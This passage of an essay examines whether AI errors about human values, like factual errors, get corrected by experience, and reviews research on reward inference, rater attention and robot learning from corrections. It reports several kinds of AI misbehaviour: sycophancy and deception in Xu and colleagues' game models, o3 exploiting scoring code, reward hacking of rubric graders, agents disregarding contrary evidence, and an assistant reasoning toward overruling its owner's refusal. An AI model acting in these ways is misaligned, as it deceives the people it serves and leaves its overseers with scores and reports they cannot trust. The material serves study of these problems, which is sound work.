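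If observed behaviour differs even slightly from what a model assumes, the inferred reward function can be far from the true one. No guarantee against this is possible for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, because very different reward functions can lead to nearly identical behaviour. For example, in the standard model, a person choosing between two options whose values differ by 0.01 picks the better one 50.25% of the time. If the values were reversed, she would pick the same option 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the observed frequency is therefore enough to get her preference backwards.

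The theorem also holds if one considers only reward functions of a fixed, large size. The part that affects behaviour can still be tiny, and arguably too small to matter, because nearly all of that size can consist of potential shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

Errors in the model's settings can be just as damaging. Suppose the owner discounts the future at 0.95 and the assistant assumes 0.96. Shaping that is neutral at 0.95 then leaves a remainder of 0.01 times Φ of the next situation. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so the remainder can be too. Skalse and Abate prove that the method can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 if there is any mismatch in the discount rate, however small. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so some mismatch is likely.

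A mistake about how actions lead to results can also cause the AI to misjudge what its owner wants. If the assistant thinks a bus seat is free 60% of the time when the true figure is 50%, it will treat the wrong reward functions as equivalent.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they begin with a negative result. For any task with continuous actions and any set of observations, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward function the AI gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They deliberately place the person's departures from the model at exactly the actions the AI observed, a pattern that real people are unlikely to show.

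Their main theorem gives a guarantee under stated assumptions:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model is its average difference from the real person in nats per choice, the same measure used for the coin. If c is 1 and the model is as far off as a probability of 0.5 is from 0.6, the right-hand side is about 0.04. Halving the error halves this limit.

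The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes someone less likely to choose an option, raising it further must not make that option attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues find this natural but give a simple navigation task that violates it. They also assume that a single reward function fits the data best.

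One set of tests of this prediction used small simulated worlds where an agent had to reach a goal without getting stuck in lava. The simulated people either overestimated their control over events or cared too much about immediate rewards. A second set used Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Some simulated players misjudged the engine's power, and others were still learning. In all these tests, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

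In a test with real behaviour, researchers recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An AI that assumed they were near-perfect pilots was wrong about where they were trying to land. As the researchers made its model of the players more accurate, its estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved.

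This is encouraging evidence for tasks in which the AI is given almost everything about the goal in advance. In Lunar Lander it had to find only one number, the pad's position, and it was given the information that players wanted to land there rather than avoid it. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no single best-fitting reward function, and that the distance used in the theorem can be tiny for two reward functions that rank everything in opposite orders. Their own results are also limited, because they describe the worst case over a huge range of reward functions and don't measure how often ordinary inferences fail. They acknowledge that a narrower range might allow better guarantees if it still contains the true reward function.

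The two positions are compatible. Skalse and Abate also show that a modelling error does little harm if the person acts just as the model would expect of someone with slightly different values. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes nearly the same condition, that the demonstrator is only slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, and shows that the AI can then learn a reward function that works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator would.

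Many human failings don't meet this condition. Apart from random noise, a rational person in the position of Alice, the procrastinator, would do the task on the first day or never. No small change to her values would make it rational to wait until the ninth day.

### Comparisons made with limited attention

When raters split almost evenly between two answers, the usual reward model treats the answers as about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that one answer may instead be much worse in a way that takes effort to notice, such as a subtle factual error in fluent prose.

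Xing represents this with a small change to the standard formula:

log odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

"Value" here means what the rater would conclude after careful thought. The default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. Raters choose A about 55% of the time if attention is 1 and the values differ by 0.2, and also if attention is 0.1 and the values differ by 2. The labels depend only on the product of attention and value difference, so we can't tell from them whether the answers are nearly equal or very different in value. A larger reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem.

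Low attention also makes each label less informative. Suppose two answers differ in value by 1, and developers want to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's formula, they need at least 4 labels if attention is 1 and at least 325 if it is 0.1. If attention is zero, no number of labels is enough, just as no amount of behaviour can distinguish between the two equivalent accounts of a person.

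If raters paid equally little attention to every comparison, the reward model would still learn the right order, because their inattention would only rescale the values. It can learn the wrong order when some differences are easier to see than others. Suppose answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and that 52.5% of raters prefer A to B, 52.5% prefer A to C, and 62% prefer B to C because C's flaw is obvious beside B. The majority is right in each comparison. But a standard reward model has to give each answer a single score, and the scores that best fit these votes are about 0.33 for B, 0.27 for A and 0 for C, which wrongly puts B first.

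Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If each model had a single score, the margins of victory would add up consistently around any loop of models. About 4.2% of the variation didn't fit this pattern, whereas chance alone would produce 2.5% on average. This is evidence against a single score, though the misfit is small. Uneven attention could explain it, but so could combining the votes of people with different tastes. The evidence was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

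A second dataset suggests a possible remedy, which is to record how long people take to choose. In it, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was, but their response times carried more, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Judging angles is much simpler than judging essays, but annotation companies could record response times at little cost.

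### More environments and more kinds of feedback

An AI assistant can also learn more by seeing people in different circumstances. Suppose the owner gives up 60 minutes of sleep to avoid arriving 20 minutes late. If she chooses rationally, a minute of lateness is at least three times as bad for her as a minute of lost sleep. If she later refuses to give up 60 minutes to avoid a 10-minute delay, lateness is at most six times as bad. Together, these choices put the ratio between three and six. An assistant that saw only choices like the first could not find the upper limit.

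*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It describes a reward function as a set of weights on features such as sleep and lateness, and each piece of feedback rules out some of the possible weights. If an environment never offers a choice that involves a particular trade-off, even unlimited feedback there leaves the weights uncertain. Feedback from a second environment that offers such a choice can narrow them further.

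They also compared kinds of feedback and found that, with only five pieces, demonstrations narrowed the possibilities most, because a demonstration implies that the person rejected many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, direct comparisons narrowed them most, because a person can compare any two courses of events. Emergency stops were the least informative in both cases, because a stop shows only that the person preferred halting to what would have come next.

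A test of how well the learned rewards carried over used 50 small grid worlds with the same reward function and different layouts, 10 of which were kept for testing. When an algorithm chose the most informative worlds first and then the feedback within them, the learner performed perfectly in the test worlds with every kind of feedback. With the same amount of randomly chosen feedback, it made serious mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, reports a related proof that learning from sufficiently different environments can guarantee good behaviour in new ones even if the exact reward function remains unknown.

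Variety therefore removes much of the uncertainty about how a person weighs one thing against another, but it doesn't rule out the anti-rational account. Larian and colleagues assume an expert teacher who knows the true reward function and almost never makes a mistake. If the teacher were anti-rational, every piece of feedback would eliminate the half of the possibilities that contains the true reward function, and the AI would become steadily more certain of its opposite.

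### What would restore identification

The missing information has to come from something other than behaviour. In economics, researchers often fix the value of one option. Kang's example is a study of when to replace a bus engine, where the model specifies the value of replacing it. With that value fixed, researchers can use the standard model of choice to calculate the other values from behaviour. For example, in a one-off choice, if someone takes the train 73% of the time and stays at home 27% of the time, the train is worth ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 more than staying at home. If the value of staying at home is fixed at 0, the train is worth about 1.

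Researchers can also assume more about how people think. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) gives conditions under which a researcher can infer from choices what people value, how much effort attention takes them and even which false beliefs they hold. This is compatible with Xing's result because Xing allows attention to vary freely from one comparison to the next, while the economic model links the value of each option and the effort of attention to separate things that a researcher can observe. Parts of what people value may still remain unknown if the researcher doesn't know their beliefs beforehand.

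Any assumption about how people make mistakes has to fit the people concerned. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to model human error treat a person's way of behaving as fixed, although people get better at tasks with practice. An AI that ignores this may take a beginner's mistakes for preferences.

What people say about their own choices is another source of evidence about their values. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) describes a method that asks people how likely they would be to choose an option and combines their answers with what they actually chose. The method works even if the answers are biased, as long as they reflect the same hidden traits as the real choices. Researchers need both kinds of data from the same people to get an exact result, and otherwise can only put bounds on it.

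A more direct approach is to examine how someone reaches a decision. If the poker player were a computer program, we could read its code to see whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from the opponent's confidence. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that this works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. Anyone who tried to read a person's reasons from a brain scan would face the same difficulty.

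People infer what others want all the time, seemingly without any of these methods, and they often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour and which desires are likely. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could have derived them from observation alone.

Developers could write such assumptions into an AI, or it could learn them from text, where people often describe each other as wanting one thing and doing another by mistake. Learning them from text is plausible for language models, and would explain why they can predict human judgements without treating anti-rational accounts as serious possibilities. But the AI would then also learn the writers' blind spots. If people commonly mistake a habit for a desire, an AI that has learned to interpret behaviour as they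 do will make the same mistake, and it will still correctly predict what they say, so those predictions won't reveal the error.

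## Factual errors that also escape correction

An AI that misunderstands people's values may still predict everything they say, so its predictions wouldn't reveal the error. Factual errors can also go uncorrected, because a false belief about the world can lead an AI to avoid the experiences that would contradict it.

Suppose the assistant believes the footpath to the station takes 25 minutes, when it takes 10. The road takes 16, so the assistant always sends its owner by road, and she always arrives when it predicted. Her trip takes six minutes longer than it needs to every morning, but the mistake never produces a prediction error. If such mistakes are common, reality corrects world models less reliably than the argument's premise implies.

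### How experience can confirm a false belief

Economists call the assistant's situation a self-confirming equilibrium. It acts sensibly given what it believes, and nothing it experiences contradicts the belief. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the idea to people with misspecified models. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply it to AI. They describe a loop:

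1. The AI acts, and its actions determine what data it sees.
2. It adopts whichever of its hypotheses fits that data best, even if none fits well.
3. It takes the action that looks best under that hypothesis.

If the third step leads back to the action it was already taking, the AI has settled, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Their main example is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, which OpenAI's GPT-4o showed in 2025. The AI can either agree or correct the user. Its hypotheses contain a single number, θ. It expects users to approve of agreement with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent users who like both. If it agrees a share *s* of the time, the best-fitting value is

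θ = s × (approval of agreement) + (1 − s) × (1 − approval of honesty)

and it prefers to agree whenever θ is above 0.5.

Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of honesty 80%. An AI that always agrees gets 60% approval, sets θ to 0.6, concludes that honesty would earn only 40%, and keeps agreeing. Its approval continues to match its prediction, so it never corrects its false belief about honesty. An AI that starts out honest gets 80% approval, sets θ to 0.2 and stays honest. Which belief an AI ends up with depends on whether it starts out agreeing more or less than 75% of the time.

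An AI that knew both approval rates would choose the behavior with the higher one. An AI that tracks only the single number θ is certain to settle on honesty only if users approve of honesty more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. If both rates are below half, the AI switches back and forth. Suppose users approve of agreement 30% of the time and of honesty 40% of the time. After agreeing for a while, the AI expects honesty to be approved 70% of the time. It switches to honesty, gets 40%, and then expects agreement to be approved 60% of the time. Its predictions keep failing, but it can't learn the true rates from these failures because no value of θ fits both.

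The false belief in this example is about what people approve of, so it is part of the value model. False beliefs about other facts can escape correction in the same way. An assistant that assumed buses are on time only as often as trams are late would expect a 40% on-time rate from the bus if the tram's rate was 60%. It could keep choosing the tram and never discover that the bus is on time 80% of the time.

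Xu and colleagues' other model concerns a factual belief, the chance of getting caught. Honesty earns 10 points, successful deception 100 and failed deception −100, so deception scores higher on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. Suppose the AI can only consider chances between 0 and 10%. Even if people catch it eight times out of ten, the closest belief available to it is 10%, so it keeps deceiving. An AI that can consider anything from 10% to 60% would learn from trying deception that honesty scores higher. But while it stays honest it gets no evidence about the risk, so a dangerously optimistic belief can survive.

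The researchers tested six language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 Nano, over 50 rounds, showing them the ten latest outcomes. The models were reliably honest only under the approval rates that the theory predicted, and they often got stuck agreeing when both rates were high. In the deception game, models with an overconfident prompt deceived nearly every time, even when capture was almost certain, while models with a pessimistic prompt stayed honest even when there was no risk. The researchers take this as a reason to restrict what an AI can believe, which would mean using a permanent factual error as a safety measure. But they set these beliefs through prompts, so the models may have just followed instructions, and the deception experiment is weak evidence that training produces such fixed beliefs.

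### What untried actions hide

This kind of error can occur even without a misspecified model. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) construct an agent whose world model is exactly right about everything it has done but wrong about what it hasn't tried.

The agent chooses one of three actions, and success is worth 1 point. Its world model predicts that all three will fail. Its planner compares only actions 1 and 2, and picks action 1 if they tie. Action 1 always fails, as predicted, so the agent earns nothing and never discovers that action 3 would have succeeded every time.

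If action 2 would always succeed, the agent lost the point because of an error in its world model, since the planner would have chosen action 2 if the model had predicted this. If action 2 would always fail, the agent lost the point because its planner never considers action 3. The agent produces the same record in both cases, however long it runs. Zhu and colleagues prove that an analyst who has this record and knows both the planner and the world model can do no better than guess which one caused the loss.

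Trying action 2 repeatedly answers the question. In simulated worlds, 400 pairs of cases had identical records but differed in one untried action. Analysis of the records found the right cause 50.25% of the time, and targeted tests raised this to 100%. Such tests take many trials when two actions differ only slightly, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to tell which is better.

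Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer can predict an AI's choices in new conditions. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how patients respond to two treatments. Treatment A helps 40% of them and treatment B helps 60%. Then patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two world models fit all the earlier data equally well:

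| World model | Helped by A, with the second drug | Helped by B, with the second drug |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 80% | 40% |

An observer can't tell which of these the AI has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose. The AI also can't tell from the earlier data which one is true. If it has learned the wrong one, it will discover this only after patients start taking the second drug.

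Observing the AI in more environments narrows the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that conditions have changed in some unspecified way can't rule out any choice. They also assume that the observer knows what outcome the AI is trying to achieve. If its operative values could be anything, its past behaviour puts no limits on what it will do in new conditions.

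Medical predictions can also escape correction when they determine who gets treated. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The hospital's model predicts a lower chance for people who have had stem-cell transplants, so they don't get ECMO. They fare worse without it, which seems to confirm the prediction, and the hospital doesn't notice if improved machines could now save them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm a group of patients in this way and still distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients well.

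### Evidence that fails to change the theory

A model can also predict accurately while having the wrong theory. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict planets' paths, even in solar systems it had not seen. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a different nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. Its orbit predictions had not revealed this error.

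Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, gave a Claude agent simulated worlds with altered laws of physics. In five of them, drag rose with speed to the power of 1.6 instead of in direct proportion. The agent's proposed laws passed tests on unseen motion in all five, but only one had the right exponent. In one trial, the agent's analysis suggested an exponent of about 1.54, but it chose direct proportion because that was simpler. The study was unfinished and had only 20 graded trials of altered laws, so it doesn't show how often wrong laws pass such tests.

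Agents can also see contrary evidence and disregard it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, asked AI agents questions about real biological datasets, then removed or reversed the evidence in the data. Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without any. In just 41% of cases, they answered correctly, reacted when the evidence was removed, and followed it when it was reversed. One agent named a gene even after noticing that it was missing from the dataset.

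Hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93% on ten tasks, which suggests that the agents had been relying on prior knowledge over the data. That can be reasonable when a single dataset contradicts established biology. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of their records and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. The three models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, agents are not always as careful as the model in Bushnaq's story, which traces a failed calculation back to its faulty logarithms.

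### Priors and decision theories

Some faults in how an agent forms beliefs may persist however intelligent the agent becomes. According to the Arbital entry that describes goals as reflectively consistent, prior probabilities and decision theories don't reliably correct themselves either.

A prior is how plausible an agent finds each hypothesis before it sees any evidence. By default, an agent that redesigns itself will keep its prior, updated on what it has observed, for the same reason it keeps its goals. Evidence usually corrects a bad prior, but some bad priors persist despite it.

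Arbital's example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens enormous harm unless the agent hands over money. Suppose the stranger threatens to harm 10³⁰ people, and the agent assigns the threat a prior probability of 1 in 10²⁰ of being real. The expected number of people harmed is then 10¹⁰, so the agent pays. If it refused and no harm followed, it would learn almost nothing, because it was already nearly certain of that outcome.

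A decision theory is a rule for turning beliefs and goals into choices. An AI with a bad decision theory can use it to conclude that it should keep it, just as an AI with a bad goal can conclude that it should keep that goal. According to Arbital, this is one reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied decision theory rather than computer vision, where it expected a sufficiently advanced AI to fix its own mistakes.

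In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that these faults won't fix themselves, but suggests building an AI that defers to the prior and decision theory that people would endorse on reflection. Yudkowsky replies that people who have never heard of Pascal's mugging could give an AI a prior that works well throughout training but later fails in a rare case. Both look to people to correct these faults, so in this respect the faults are largely like errors in values.

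### Where language models get factual feedback

Language models first learn by predicting text, most of which people wrote. Training penalises a model for failing to predict the text, whether or not the text is true. At this stage, a model learns about both facts and values from what people wrote.

Training on text can still favour the truth, because careless mistakes tend to differ from one another while correct answers agree. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of every size gave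 it slightly under 50%, and most of that shortfall came from differences in solution length.

The models did somewhat favor the truth over a different consistent false rule, so consistency doesn't fully explain which errors survive. These models are also tiny by commercial standards. Even so, the result suggests that predicting text will not by itself remove a misconception that many writers share and apply consistently.

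Later training can add checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes two common checks. One compares the answer with a known solution, and the other runs the model's code against a set of tests. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof.

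People still choose the problems and write the tests, and METR caught o3 exploiting code that scored its work. A proof checker also can't verify that a theorem is the one somebody wanted. But the validity of a step in a proof doesn't depend on how convincing it sounds.

Researchers can also get answers by waiting for events to happen. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model on prediction-market questions, and it matched or beat the accuracy of much larger models such as OpenAI's o1. In a later paper, *Future-as-Label* (2026), a similar method improved a model's Brier score by 27%. This score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so an 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that keeps doing this with live events, storing each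 forecast and training on the result once the outcome is known.

According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), verifiable rewards fail for the vast majority of real-world tasks. Developers can instead use rubrics, which divide quality into separate criteria for another model to grade. For a letter of condolence, the criteria might be that it mentions the person who died and avoids giving advice.

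Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that models learn to exploit weak graders, for example by satisfying only part of a multi-part criterion. The models' scores rose in training, but three stronger AI judges did not find the same improvement. Better graders reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Even strong graders that followed the rubric sometimes preferred answers that judges without a rubric considered worse overall, so the criteria were incomplete. If the rubric were for condolence letters, for example, developers would eventually have to ask people who have received some what it leaves out.

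### Experiments on the world and on people

These cases support a narrower version of the asymmetry. Not every false belief about the world is corrected automatically, but an experiment can usually expose one. Testing a belief about human values requires a person's response or a record of one.

The footpath example fits this claim. Anyone with a watch can correct the assistant's estimate by walking the path once. If the assistant thinks the path has even a modest chance of being quicker, it has a reason to check, whatever its goal is. But it has to learn from her, or from what she has said or done before, whether she would rather take the muddy path than the noisy road.

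Some factual errors escape correction because the experiments that would expose them are too dangerous or too expensive, and no experiment will correct an agent's bad decision theory. The overconfident deceiver runs the relevant experiment in every round and learns nothing from it, but anyone else who looked at its record could see that people had caught it eight times out of ten. One advantage of factual evidence is that an observer with better hypotheses can use data that the original learner misread.

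Many facts about people can also be learned only by studying them. For example, nobody can find out how treatments A and B work alongside the second drug without patients. But doctors can count recoveries without assuming that patients choose sensibly, so a medical trial can decide between the two world models in the table. No experiment on the owner's behaviour can decide between Armstrong and Mindermann's rational and anti-rational accounts of her.

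Existing records, such as the everyday writing about values Millidge points to, reduce the need to survey more people. They are less useful when an AI creates options nobody has faced. If it designs a new kind of city, it can test the materials' strength overnight without consulting anyone, but it can't look up whether people would be glad to live there.

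## Whether mispredicted human reactions expose errors about values

If people hate living in the new city, they will complain or move away, and an AI that expected them to be glad will have predicted wrongly. The argument's third premise allows for this, since it says that wrong values yield no failed predictions *except about people*. A critic can reply that this exception covers nearly everything that matters, because what people want affects what they say, buy, avoid and protest against. An AI that is wrong about what they want will keep mispredicting these actions until ordinary learning corrects the error, just as it corrects a wrong timetable.

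Suppose the household assistant is 90% sure that its owner doesn't mind calls at 5:30. If it is right, there is a 10% chance that she will grumble on any given morning, and if it is wrong, an 80% chance. The odds that it is right start at 9 to 1. They fall to 9 to 8 after one grumble and to 9 to 64 after a second, which leaves the assistant about 88% sure that she minds.

### The exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky

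Christiano relied on a version of this view when he proposed, in comments on Arbital, an AI that is motivated to defer to people's considered judgements. He preferred this to building in the right settings by hand, partly because developers already need the same techniques to make an AI defer to human values.

Another Arbital page, unsigned but evidently also Christiano's, explains this more fully with the example of a user who tells an AI to paint all the cars pink. The AI treats the order as evidence about which steps the user would approve of. The user wants the cars painted but also cares about side effects and will reject a plan that causes large ones, so the AI learns to avoid such plans. How hard it is for the AI to learn each of these things is then an empirical question.

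Yudkowsky answered that the proposal "the AI will just predict that by modeling humans" may only move the unsolved problem into whatever does the modelling. An AI trained to predict what people approve of might learn a compact rule that fits nearly all their judgements, such as maximising the sum of everyone's welfare. The rule could then fail in a case such as Pascal's mugging, as a bad prior could. Early tests might not reveal this, because a simple system can seem to have learned a concept perfectly when it is tested on the same problems it was trained on.

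Yudkowsky also suspected that Christiano was picturing a superintelligence with access to brain scans, which would predict people about as well as anything could. Yudkowsky was concerned about a less capable AI that nobody yet trusts enough to make smarter, and whose failures could kill people before anyone noticed a wrong prediction. Christiano replied that he wasn't imagining superintelligences and felt just as good about applying the argument to existing machine learning systems.

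Christiano's position is strong for small, frequent mistakes, because the AI can learn from people's reaction to each one. It is weaker for rare, very harmful mistakes, because the first reaction may come too late to prevent the harm.

### A robot arm that estimates how well it understands people

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for a robot to detect when a person wants something the robot cannot represent. The robot arm carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. In the first experiment, it could represent three aims: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping the cup away from a laptop. Each hypothesis about what a person wants gives these aims different weights.

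Most such robots treat whatever a person does as evidence about which hypothesis is right. This one also estimates a number, β, that measures how well each hypothesis explains the person's behaviour:

probability of a path ∝ e^(−β × cost of the path under the hypothesis)

If one path has a reward 1 higher than another, a β of 3 makes the higher-reward path about 20 times as likely, while a β of 0.01 makes it only 1% more likely. When β is close to zero, every hypothesis predicts nearly random movement, so the robot can't use the person's behaviour to tell the hypotheses apart and keeps the beliefs it started with.

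Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right aim with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, an aim missing from the robot's hypotheses, β was low and no hypothesis stood out. The researchers then changed the starting position so that some of the paths that avoided people's bodies also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred from those paths, with a high β, that people wanted to protect the laptop.

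The robot could also be unsure even when the right aim was among those it could consider. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the mathematically ideal path went straight down. Single demonstrations therefore left the robot uncertain, though all 12 together led it to the right aim.

Twelve other people corrected the arm while it was moving. The robot compares each push with the gentlest push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes efficiently, by pressing it straight down. Someone who twists the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but with far more effort than lowering it required, so β is low. The researchers recalculated β for each recorded push, varying which features the robot knew about. β was significantly higher when these included the feature the person was correcting.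 Pushes meant to correct a feature the robot didn't know about also changed features it did know about, so a robot that learned from every push would have acquired preferences nobody had.

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 12 people who had never worked with the robot. The arm either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks the robot's model left out the feature at fault. Each person taught two versions of the robot without knowing how either worked. One version assumed its model could explain every correction. The other learned less from a correction when its model was less likely to explain it. Everyone saw the ideal path in advance, so the researchers could measure how far each version fell short of it.

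When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the version that estimated β ended up closer to the ideal path (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, the two versions did not differ significantly. Participants noticed less unwanted learning in the version that estimated β, but they didn't rate it better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. Estimating β helped the robot avoid learning the wrong thing, but without a feature for "upright" it still could not learn what participants wanted.

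Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot in this position could ask for clarification or, in some settings, ignore the correction. A robot that ignores the correction avoids learning something false from it, but keeps doing what the person objected to.

They also acknowledge, as a fundamental limitation, that a robot's hypotheses can all be wrong and still explain a person's input fairly well. The robot then mistakes its own ignorance for slight noise, much as it did with the laptop. A richer set of hypotheses makes this more likely, because some wrong hypothesis will usually fit. More varied input helps, since a single wrong hypothesis is less likely to fit all of it. The robot also can't tell from a low β whether it lacks the right aim or has the wrong account of how people act on their aims.

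### What surprise leaves open

This last limitation applies to any AI that learns from people's reactions. Suppose the assistant offers to book a taxi on rainy mornings because it believes that its owner would rather pay than get wet. She keeps refusing, and it considers three explanations:

| Explanation | Chance of refusal | Before any refusal | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
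| Right about her values; she sometimes slips at random | 10% | 85% | 38.6% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Right about her values; she has a steady bias against any offer made before breakfast | 90% | 10% | 40.9% | 62.3% | 66.2% |
| Wrong about her values | 90% | 5% | 20.5% | 31.2% | 33.1% |

By Bayes' rule, three refusals make random slips a very unlikely explanation. The odds between the other two explanations remain two to one, however many more refusals follow. The assistant can infer from its surprise that some part of its model of her is wrong, but it can't tell which part.

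The refusals also become less surprising. The assistant initially put the chance of a refusal at 22%, and after three refusals it puts the chance at 89%. It now predicts her behaviour about as well as anyone could, without knowing whether she wants the taxi. If a wanted taxi helps her as much as an unwanted one harms her, and her annoyance at being overruled doesn't count, the assistant will expect that booking one against her word would help her.

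The assistant could settle the question by making the offer the evening before instead, when a bias that only operates before breakfast wouldn't affect her answer. She would then have a 10% chance of refusing if she wants the taxi and a 90% chance if she doesn't. One evening refusal would change the odds from 2 to 1 for the bias to 9 to 2 against it, and a second would make them about 40 to 1 against.

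An AI can therefore often find out which belief was wrong, if it has thought of the right explanations and can find a situation in which they predict different things. But Armstrong and Mindermann's rational and anti-rational accounts of a person make the same predictions in every situation. Hong and colleagues' experiments are more reassuring, because small errors in the model of a person led to only small errors in the inferred reward.

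### Robots that ask about what they missed

More recent robots ask people directly. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee and guides it past a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The demonstrations could be identical in both cases.

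In their method, a language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary, such as the distance to an apple, so part of what the robot learns about human values comes from the language model. People tend to hold steady whatever they are attending to, so the robot measures how much each remaining feature varies across demonstrations and flags those that vary widely. It then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

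In one study, 12 people gave demonstrations to a real robot arm under three conditions. The quality of the learned reward rose by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the neglected feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when people first watched the robot perform the task using its current learned reward. Those who watched often misidentified what was wrong. People's reactions to visible behaviour may therefore be poor evidence about the underlying error, even when they know the goal and are trying to help.

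This result has two caveats. The researchers made sure that the robot always named the correct feature, and the improvement depended on a special weighting of the new demonstrations in the learning algorithm. Without that weighting, the reward got worse even after the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant.

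A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), had the robot show two movements and ask which one the person preferred. The robot discards what the earlier demonstrations implied about the neglected features and asks about those features instead. In simulation, it did 13% better than the standard method after five questions, and 30.8% better in the most favourable case. In a study with 12 people, targeted questions improved the learned reward, and so did advice about what to attend to.

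However, if the robot wrongly decides that people neglected a feature, it throws away good information about it. In some simulations, focusing on one feature also made performance peak after a few questions and then decline, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes another way to reduce ambiguity, in which the person moves an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only that object can explain the correction.

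### Correct predictions that hide errors about values

All these methods assume that people's answers reflect what they want. Yudkowsky challenges that assumption in point 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, arguing that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best predictor of their ratings will also predict those errors.

Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a more fluent wrong one, and 60% of them prefer the wrong one. A model that predicts raters will choose what serves them best gives a 20% chance that a rater prefers the wrong answer, while a model that has learned their weakness for fluent prose gives a 60% chance. Their average Brier scores are 0.40 and 0.24, and training favours the second model because lower scores are better.

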